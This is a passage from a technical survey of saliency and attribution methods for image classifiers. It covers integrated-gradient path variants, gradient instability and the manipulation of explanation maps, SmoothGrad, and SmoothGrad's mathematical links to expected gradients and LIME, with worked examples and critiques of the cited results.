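|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Manifold IG, black baseline | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
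| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG, black baseline | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG also had the best overall score of all ten methods on ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours, and the best average in the pointing game. Blur IG did better on the pet images with ResNet18, 0.546 to 0.521. Computing a Spectral IG map took 1.21 seconds, slightly longer than the 1.05 seconds for IG.

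Much of Spectral IG's advantage over IG depends on the black baseline, however. On ResNet18, Spectral IG led by 0.19 with a black baseline but by only 0.01 (0.314 to 0.304) when both methods started from a blurred copy of the image. With a mean-colour baseline, Guided IG scored slightly higher than Spectral IG, 0.332 to 0.325. Kim and colleagues conclude from these figures that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline, and its score did vary by only 0.03. But someone who already uses IG could get most of the benefit by changing the baseline.

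Going from coarse to fine does not by itself improve on plain IG. With the same fading schedule but fixed cosine waves in place of the singular components, the average score over three collections and three networks was 0.273, compared with 0.405 for Spectral IG and about 0.288 for plain IG. The overlap $\omega$ also matters. On the pet images with ResNet18, the score was 0.518 at $\omega = 0.5$ and 0.363 at $\omega = 0.6$. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the path becoming too similar to IG's, but IG itself scored 0.379, so something else must be involved. On text, strict ordering did worse than IG in three of four settings. There is no reason to expect the strongest components of a matrix of word representations to be the most meaningful.

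Kim and colleagues used Fourier spectra to confirm that broad patterns appear before fine ones, but did not measure how close the intermediate images were to the training data. They also say that the theorem about squared error justifies the order of the components but doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful to the network.

### Staying among pictures a generator can draw

A more direct way to get natural pictures is to produce them with a generative model. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture of 192 by 192 pixels into a code $z$ of 9,216 numbers, a twelfth as many as in the original, and its decoder $g$ turns a code back into a picture. The pictures that the decoder can produce form a curved surface in the space of all pictures, which approximates the surface, or manifold, of natural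 images. A straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves it, as a straight tunnel between two cities passes below the earth's surface.

Manifold IG looks for the shortest route that stays on the surface, called a geodesic. The length of a route $z(t)$ is the distance that the decoded picture travels,

$$\int_0^1 \lVert J_g(z(t))\, z'(t) \rVert\, dt,$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. To find the route, a program

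1. encodes the baseline and the photograph and places evenly spaced codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ on the line between them,
2. shifts the codes in between, by gradient descent, to reduce $\sum_i \lVert g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)\rVert^2$, and
3. decodes them all and sums the classifier's gradients along the resulting pictures.

In Zaher and colleagues' example, a dog's nose appears before the rest of the dog, and the classifier's confidence rises gradually instead of jumping early and staying flat.

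On the pet pictures, Manifold IG had an infidelity of 1.86, against 7.65 for IG. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting from the map how the output responds to perturbations, so lower is better. Manifold IG's map also changed much less when the picture changed slightly (0.17 against 0.87). Zaher and colleagues then altered pictures so that IG's maps imitated the map of another picture, while the predicted class stayed the same. With ResNet18, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.48 for IG, where 1 means identical. However, they designed the attack against IG, and they acknowledge that one designed against Manifold IG might succeed.

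Several details of the set-up weaken the claim that the path follows natural images. The autoencoder could not reproduce plain black or white baselines, so Zaher and colleagues added such pictures to its training data, which puts black on the surface without making it a natural image. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the photographs. They judged the realism of the intermediate pictures from examples, without measuring it.

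In the later comparison by Kim and colleagues, Manifold IG scored about the same as IG, as the table shows. This is not a fair test of geodesics, because they ran only two steps of the path search, while Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300. With so few steps, Manifold IG was probably close to Enhanced IG, an older method that follows the straight line between the codes.

### Distances measured by the classifier

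Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, bend the path with the classifier's own gradients and need no generator. In their geometry, a small step $\delta$ has length $|\nabla F \cdot \delta|$, the amount by which it changes the output. The length of a path is then

$$\int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\big|\, dt,$$

which is the total distance the output moves up and down along the way. This hardly pins down a path. Every route on which the output rises steadily has the same length, $F(x) - F(x')$, and all of them are shortest. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the geometry is degenerate, though they expect no practical trouble from it. Their algorithms in fact use other costs, which penalise the size of the gradient in every direction, so the path goes around steep regions or crosses them quickly.

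The paper justifies its method with a new axiom, that the absolute values of the attributions should add up to the absolute change in output. This would rule out large positive and negative attributions that cancel in the total. The paper states a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic, but the linear function $F = x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 0.5)$, every path gives attributions of 1 and −0.5, whose absolute values add up to 1.5, while the output changes by only 0.5. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, and here no such path reaches the input. The axiom is also undesirable, because the second pixel, $x_2$, does count against the class.

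For photographs, Salek and Enguehard start with points on the straight line and move them to reduce a sum of two terms, the distance from the line and the size of the gradient, balanced by a weight $\beta$. (The published formula has a minus sign before the gradient term, which would push the path toward regions with large gradients.) They tested the method on 100 photographs from the public Pascal VOC dataset, using the convolutional network ConvNeXt and a black baseline. Masking the top-ranked pixels lowered the class probability more than it did with IG, with summary scores of 0.27 and 0.21. In one example, the map covers black jet aircraft that IG leaves out, because a bent path can brighten a black pixel and darken it again.

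The method took about 840 seconds per picture, compared with one second for IG. Salek and Enguehard lacked the computing time to tune $\beta$ or to report confidence intervals. The method also doesn't keep the path near the training data, and they warn that a large $\beta$ can push it far from meaningful pictures. Because the path depends on the classifier, the method loses linearity, as Guided IG does.

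### Diffusion paths and the generator's share of the map

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, are the newest source of paths. According to *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024), the intermediate pictures on a path often stray from the training data. It builds a path from short straight segments, each with less noise around the target picture than the one before, and reports cleaner maps and better scores than traditional path methods. *Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a conditional generative model to produce the path. Tangentially aligned IG changes the starting point instead. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), it constructs a baseline for which the map points along the surface of natural images.

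Any map made this way depends on two models, the classifier and the generator. A pixel that has no effect on the classifier's output gets zero attribution whichever generator is used, because its derivative is zero on every path. But the generator does affect how the attribution is divided among the other pixels. In the earlier example $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, two generators that have learned slightly different distributions might produce different paths, one along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ and the other along $x_2 = \sqrt{x_1}$. The attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the curve, so the first path gives attributions of $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and the second gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$.

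A generator can also hide what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's small watermark in the corner. An autoencoder that compresses pictures twelvefold may well drop the watermark. If it does, the watermark is missing from every picture on the path, including the last, so the map can't show it. The attributions add up to the reconstruction's score, not the photograph's. Salek and Enguehard raise a milder form of this concern, that paths confined to plausible pictures may obscure a model's biases.

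This is a serious defect for someone looking for such shortcuts, and a plain path that passes through unnatural images may be the better tool. The objection has less force if the question is how the classifier responds to ordinary variation among photographs, because the variation the generator has learned is then part of the question. Even so, users should know how much of the map comes from the generator. They could find out by explaining the same classifier with two separately trained generators and comparing the maps, a test that Zaher and colleagues did not run.

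## The gradient at a single input

A gradient map needs no baseline, path or generator, because it uses only the derivative at the photograph itself. But a derivative gives the rate of change over an infinitely small step, and the function may behave quite differently over any step large enough to matter. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The graph of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is a straight line with a ripple of height 0.01, which most plots would hide. The derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which equals 11 at $x = 0$ and swings between −9 and 11, completing a cycle about every 0.006. Over any interval of length 0.1, the function rises by about 0.1 (between about 0.095 and 0.105). Using the slope at 0 to predict that rise would give 1.1, which is over ten times too much. The slope is negative at 47% of all points, although the function rises over every interval of this length.

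Differentiating multiplies the height of a ripple by its frequency, so a ripple with height 0.01 and frequency 1000 adds a ripple of height $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ to the gradient. A ripple that hardly affects the output can therefore dominate the gradient.

### Jumps between linear pieces

The gradients of ReLU networks can change abruptly. Each ReLU is linear on either side of its kink, so the whole network is linear within each of many small regions of image space. As Sarpong and Commey note, the gradient map is constant inside a region and jumps at the border, while the output stays continuous. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and the number of jumps grows with it.

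Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied jumps in the gradient between nearby inputs to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise.

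They also calculated how fast the similarity between the gradients at two inputs falls with depth. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path counts only if every ReLU on it is active. Suppose each input activates half of the ReLUs in a layer, and a quarter of the layer's ReLUs are active for both inputs. Then half of the ReLUs that are active for one input are also active for the other, and over $L$ layers the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other is $1/2^L$. Random weights make different paths uncorrelated, so $1/2^L$ is also the correlation between the two gradients. For ten layers it is below 0.001.

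In residual networks such as ResNet-50, the correlation falls much more slowly with depth because some connections skip layers. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how strongly each layer contributes.

This analysis is suggestive, but it doesn't settle how unstable saliency maps are. It covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. But Myana and colleagues point out that the usual training objectives do nothing to control gradients with respect to the input, so training may leave many jumps in those gradients. The analysis also concerns pairs of clearly different inputs. Two nearly identical photographs activate nearly the same ReLUs, so their gradients should be much more alike than the formula suggests.

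### Two photographs that look the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured the instability on a trained SqueezeNet, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They changed every pixel value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and compared the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. Random changes of this size reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for gradient maps, IG and DeepLIFT.

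This result is less severe than it sounds, because two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The damage was far greater when they deliberately searched for the perturbation that would change a map most without changing the predicted class. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

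Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map of one picture imitate a map of their choice. Let $h(x)$ be the saliency map, $g(x)$ the network's output and $h^t$ the target map. They looked for an altered picture $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

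The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. The search starts from the original photograph and uses gradient descent, which runs into a difficulty. Inside a linear region the gradient map doesn't change at all, so its derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a rounded version,

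$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

whose kink gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. They then tested the finished picture on the original ReLU network.

The experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures for each of six methods: gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (a gradient map that discards negative signals during the backward pass) and PatternAttribution. One picture in each pair supplied the target map, and the search altered the other to match it. In one example, an altered picture of a dog produces the map of a cat. In another, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

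All six methods could be manipulated. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, while the altered images looked like the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the output vector moved by a median distance of about 0.001. Attacks on gradient maps worked about as well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

PatternAttribution is on this list even though it gave identical maps for the two equivalent MNIST networks, so passing that test doesn't protect a method from this attack. Completeness doesn't protect IG either, because the attack hardly changes the scores of the picture and the baseline. The IG attributions still add up to about the same total, but they move from the dog's pixels to wherever the attacker wants them.

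These attacks need access to the network and hundreds of computed steps. An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain such a perturbation by accident, so Ghorbani and colleagues' results with random noise are a better guide to everyday use. The targeted attacks matter when somebody has a reason to mislead the person reading the map.

### Curvature

A classifier with two pixels is enough to show how the map can change while the output stays the same. Let

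$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(0.51,\, 0.50)$ the output is 0.51 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.50,\, 0.51)$ the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the importance from the first pixel to the second.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All pictures with the same output form a surface, or a line when there are only two pixels, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For the function above, the line on which the output is 0.51 consists of two sides of a square, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. On a circle of radius $r$, it would turn gradually, by an angle of $d/r$ over a distance $d$, where $1/r$ is the circle's curvature. The more sharply the surface curves, the faster the gradient changes direction along it.

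For a network made of softplus units, they prove that

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby pictures with the same output, and $d$ is the distance between them along the surface. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in that neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires that the gradient not come too close to zero. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on how much the map can change. ReLU is the case where $\beta$ goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

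A simple remedy is therefore to leave the network unchanged and compute the map on a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about 1. For the two-pixel classifier, the map is then $(0.5025,\, 0.4975)$ at the first input and $(0.4975,\, 0.5025)$ at the second. In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps of manipulated pictures. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful.

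However, the copy is a different function from the original classifier, and at $(0.51,\, 0.50)$ it outputs 1.20 instead of 0.51. Its map is stable partly because it no longer separates the two sides of the kink, where the original behaves differently. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and it covers gradient maps but not the other five methods. The manipulation experiments are better evidence of sharp curvature in trained networks than the theorem.

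### Gradients that the predictions don't determine

Even at a fixed image, the gradients of a classifier's logits can change without changing its predictions. Classifiers usually compute their probabilities from the logits with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, so the probabilities stay the same. But each logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be any vector. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit means nothing on its own.

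For example, if a classifier has the logits $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, only the first pixel matters, and the gradient map for the first class is $(2, 0)$. Adding $100x_2$ to both logits changes the map to $(2, 100)$, although the second pixel still has no effect on any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with Grad-CAM on an altered VGG19. The maps computed from logits highlight an upper corner of the picture wherever the object is, while the maps computed from probabilities are the same as before the alteration.

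Differentiating the probability, or the difference between two logits, solves the softmax problem because $g$ cancels, but a more general problem remains. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry to show that a model's behaviour on realistic data does not determine its derivatives in directions that lead away from that data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every realistic picture. The models $x_1$ and $6x_1 - 5x_2$ then give the same output on every such picture, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(6, -5)$. The data determine only the sum of the two derivatives, which is 1 for both models, because the two pixels always brighten together.

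If gradients can vary this freely, it is odd that the maps of ordinary networks show anything recognizable. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. They tested this on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that improved this implicit model made the maps clearer but reduced accuracy (72.2% instead of 78.0%), and training that worsened it made them less clear. If this explanation is right, a map that neatly traces a bird may show what the network associates with birds, which is not necessarily what it uses to tell species apart.

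### Map stability in current vision models

The attacks of 2017 and 2019 used networks that few people would choose today, but the problem remains. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. One of their measures, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in a map across three slightly altered copies of the photograph, so a lower value means a steadier map. The table shows five of the networks: a convolutional one, a plain vision transformer and three newer transformer designs.

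| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 | 1.123 | 0.930 |
| Gradient times input | 0.905 | 3.291 | 1.390 | 1.324 | 1.061 |
| IG | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 | 1.211 | 1.745 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.500 | 0.299 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

Gradient maps were less steady on all four transformers than on ResNet-50, and the figure for ViT-B/16 was more than three times that for ResNet-50. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because they come from averages from a single run, and a few extreme images inflate some of the results. The networks differ in size as well as design.

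Smooth activation functions evidently don't solve the problem by themselves. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, point out that vision transformers already use one, GELU, so there is no ReLU to replace. The figure for ViT-B/16 suggests that its gradients still change quickly.

Deliberate manipulation also still works. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on gradient maps, IG and a third method with ImageNet pictures. Only the strongest settings changed the network's confidence by more than 10%, and the others changed it by less than 5% on average. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted attacks to models like CLIP, which match pictures with text, again without changing the predictions.

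Some changes to a picture, such as mirroring it, are large but harmless, and the map should ideally be mirrored too. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to keep their maps consistent under such changes. The stability score nearly doubled on ViT-B/16, from 0.14 to 0.27, and rose from 0.15 to 0.23 on the larger ViT-L/16, with a small loss of accuracy. The maps also marked the object more precisely, but this gain carried over only partly to gradient-based maps.

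### Training for steadier gradients

If sharp curvature causes the trouble, one can train networks that have less of it. Adversarial training does this indirectly. At each step, it looks for the small change to the image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image collections. After adversarial training, the maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image.

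Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. Another measure of stability, which relates the change in the map to the change in the logits, got worse on all three datasets (on CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better). This may be partly because the measure divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training makes smaller. Blurring the network's internal responses during training reversed most of the deterioration on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10.

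Bhusal and colleagues derive a curvature bound to explain the connection, using a model with a single unit, $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same model to argue that fragility grows with the number of pixels. But this model's gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so a perturbation can only make the whole map brighter or fainter, or reverse its sign, without changing the relative importance of the pixels. A perturbation can move importance from a truck to a cloud only if the model has at least two units with different weights.

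Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, that a larger learning rate leads to networks with lower curvature with respect to the input. In their tests on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a larger learning rate made gradient maps more robust with almost no extra computation, while penalising curvature directly roughly quadrupled the computation. The benefit often didn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

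All of these methods produce a new network. They are useful to someone still choosing how to train one, but they can't explain a prediction made by an existing network. For example, if a hospital used them to investigate why its current system flagged a scan, the results would describe the new network instead.

### Whether an unstable map is wrong

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) states the widely held view that a small change to the input shouldn't significantly change the map if it doesn't affect the decision. Ghorbani and colleagues, who did much to expose the instability of these maps, are more careful. They argue that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the changed input, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile.

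The two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows that gradient maps can correctly differ between nearly identical inputs. At $(0.51,\, 0.50)$ a tiny change to the second pixel has no effect on the output, and at $(0.50,\, 0.51)$ the same is true of the first. A method that gave both inputs the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. In real networks it is harder to tell whether such differences come from the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the model or a limit of the method.

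Stability alone is also a poor sign of quality. Of the methods Nishankar and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the most stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090. This method multiplies a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer. Its highest-ranked pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of the images, compared with 61% for a random point.

The gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input, but users usually want to know about larger ones. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) give the example of a photograph of two dogs, which a network labelled "English springer" with 99.98% probability and "Border collie" with 0.01%. The gradient maps for both labels marked both dogs. They then altered the photograph step by step, blurring unimportant pixels and recomputing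 the gradient each time. The resulting maps linked the front dog to "English springer" and the rear one to "Border collie". This is only one picture, and the procedure changes it so much that the final map partly describes a different image, but it shows that the gradient at the original photograph can miss a distinction that appears after larger changes.

Even the smallest edit to a stored picture may be too large for the tangent to predict its effect. Most image files have 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change to a pixel is about 0.004. If $x$ in the ripple function is the brightness of a black pixel, the slope of 11 predicts that one step up will raise the output by 0.043, but the output falls by 0.003, and the slope at the new value is −6.1.

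## Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood

The slope of the ripple function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ at a single point can differ greatly from its overall trend, but averaging the slopes at nearby points cancels most of the ripple. SmoothGrad applies this idea to saliency maps by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.

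Smilkov and colleagues arrived at the method by gradually adding imperceptible noise ($\sigma = 0.01$) to a photograph and recording the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version of the photograph correctly. This suggested that much of the noise in gradient maps comes from local variations in the derivatives that have no real meaning.

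### Noise level and number of copies

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, using ImageNet photographs and the convolutional network Inception v3. The maps were clearest with noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, though the best level varied by picture. Averaging more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. In a random sample of 200 pictures, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than gradient maps and IG maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. Smilkov and colleagues were not sure why the method works, and suggested that noise might simply affect some textures more than others.

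Noise of 15% is a large change. For a colour picture with 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, a noisy copy is typically at a distance of $0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58$ from the original. Nearly every copy lies at almost exactly this distance because so many independent values contribute to it. The "neighbourhood" is therefore a thin shell around the picture, with no copies close to the picture itself. The invisible change that UNI uses for its baseline has a length of only 0.25.

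### The gradient of a smoothed model

Let $F_\sigma$ be the model's average output over noisy copies of its input:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Moving $x$ slightly moves all the copies by the same amount, so the derivative of the average is the average of the derivatives:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

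This also holds for ReLU networks, because a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on a kink. With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is therefore the gradient map of $F_\sigma$, which is a different function from the classifier.

For the ripple function, the average can be worked out exactly:

$$F_\sigma(x) = x + 0.01\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\sin(1000x).$$

With $\sigma = 0.003$ the exponential factor is $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$, so the slope at 0 falls from 11 to about 1.11. Everywhere else it lies between 0.89 and 1.11, which is close to the true trend of 1.

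Fifty copies would be too few to find this out. The slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 has a standard error of about 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. The slopes may vary less in a real network, but the advice to use 50 was based on how the maps looked, not on a measured error. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, also observe that users take few samples because more would require too much computation. Their method, SmoothDiff, avoids most of the sampling by splitting the expected derivatives across the parts of the network and averaging only at the nonlinear units.

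### Steadier maps

Smoothing makes the gradient map of the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ less sensitive to small changes in the input. The unsmoothed map changes from $(1,0)$ at $(0.51,\,0.50)$ to $(0,1)$ at $(0.50,\,0.51)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed map is about $(0.53,\,0.47)$ at the first input and $(0.47,\,0.53)$ at the second.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a general version. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the expected SmoothGrad map by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves this bound, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The published constant of 0.5 is a little too small, but the result is correct with 0.8 in its place. For example, the function $|x|$ has $G = 1$, but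 its smoothed slope changes around zero at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma \approx 0.8/\sigma$, which exceeds the theorem's limit of $0.5/\sigma$.

Nishankar and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-50 fit this, with SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity less than a third of the gradient map's. But SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. For the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ moves only about 4 in 10,000 copies of the input below 1, where the slope is nonzero.

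### What smoothing removes

The factor that shrinks the ripple applies to any rapid variation in the output, including variation the network relies on. Suppose a network responds to one pixel only when it is close to mid-grey:

$$F(x) = e^{-(x-0.5)^2/(2\cdot 0.02^2)}.$$

At $x = 0.52$ the output is 0.61 and the slope is −30. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.15$ shrinks the slope to −0.11. A second pixel that adds to the output with a constant slope of 1 would keep that slope, so its value in the SmoothGrad map would be about nine times as large in magnitude as the first pixel's. Yet turning the first pixel black would remove its entire contribution of 0.61.

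Averaging over a wider neighbourhood gives steadier maps, but they describe a smoothed function that is less like the original network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures this mismatch as the difference in expected frequency between the network and its smoothed version, where high frequencies correspond to sharp changes in the output. Reporting this difference with any SmoothGrad map would be useful, because the map alone doesn't show how much the smoothing removed.

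The noise is also added without regard to the image's content, so it destroys the similarity between neighbouring pixels and produces impossible values. With $\sigma = 0.15$, half of the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, and if brightness is spread evenly over the allowed range, about 12% of all noisy values fall outside it. *AdaptGrad* (2024), which proposes a different way of sampling, attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these values and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

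Blurring the finished map also makes it look smooth and takes less computation than SmoothGrad. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), blurred maps from IG and gradient times input located objects better than SmoothGrad versions of the same methods, except for gradient times input on ResNet18. The test placed several pictures in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right one. But blurring only averages over neighbouring pixels in the map. Unlike SmoothGrad, which averages over neighbouring pictures, it adds no information about how the network responds when the picture changes.

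### The link to expected gradients

SmoothGrad resembles expected gradients, the average of IG over many baselines, if the baselines are noisy copies of the picture. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee derive the link in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Put $x' = x + \varepsilon$. A point on the line from baseline to picture is then

$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon,$$

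which is another noisy copy with weaker noise. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ equals $-\varepsilon_i$, so

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

(The article leaves out the minus sign.) The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by its noisy input gives

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

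Sturmfels and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone. They also note that SmoothGrad always uses the full noise, while expected gradients samples all strengths from none to full.

The formulas are similar, but their different multipliers can give very different results. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, SmoothGrad times input averages to $w_i x_i$, while expected gradients averages to zero for every pixel because the noise is as often positive as negative. In general, expected gradients with this baseline measures how much the output curves around the picture rather than how steeply it rises. With a finite number of copies $k$, its average for a linear model is a random number of typical size $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{k}$. A program that plots absolute values and rescales the colours would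 then show something like a speckled gradient map, produced entirely by sampling error.

Sturmfels and colleagues also use the link to suggest a possible reason why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. In a photograph, a network can rely on one pixel from a group of similar neighbours. If the noise makes the pixels vary independently, each one carries its own information, and the credit may spread over the group. If they are right, the maps are smooth partly because the noisy pictures lack the correlations of real photographs.

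### A straight line fitted to nearby outputs

LIME uses only a classifier's outputs, so it seems unrelated to gradients. Agarwal and colleagues show that a continuous version of it has the same expected result as SmoothGrad. Their version, C-LIME, draws points $a$ from the Gaussian around the input and fits a linear function to $F(a)$ by least squares. The noise is independent across features, so the coefficient for feature $i$ is the covariance of that feature with the output, divided by the variance of the noise. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, says that this equals the average derivative:

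$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, F(a)\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

A SmoothGrad map therefore contains the slopes of the best straight-line fit to the model over the noisy copies. This seems the clearest account of what the map means, but it leaves open how good the fit is. For the ripple function at $x = 0$:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Fitted slope | Share of the output's variance explained |
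|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.07 | 89% |
| 0.003 | 1.11 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 95% |

A line fits well at the smallest scale, where it follows one side of a ripple, and at the largest, where it follows the trend. At $\sigma = 0.003$ the slope is close to the trend's, but the line predicts individual outputs badly. A user could compute the share of variance the line explains from the noisy copies with little extra computation.

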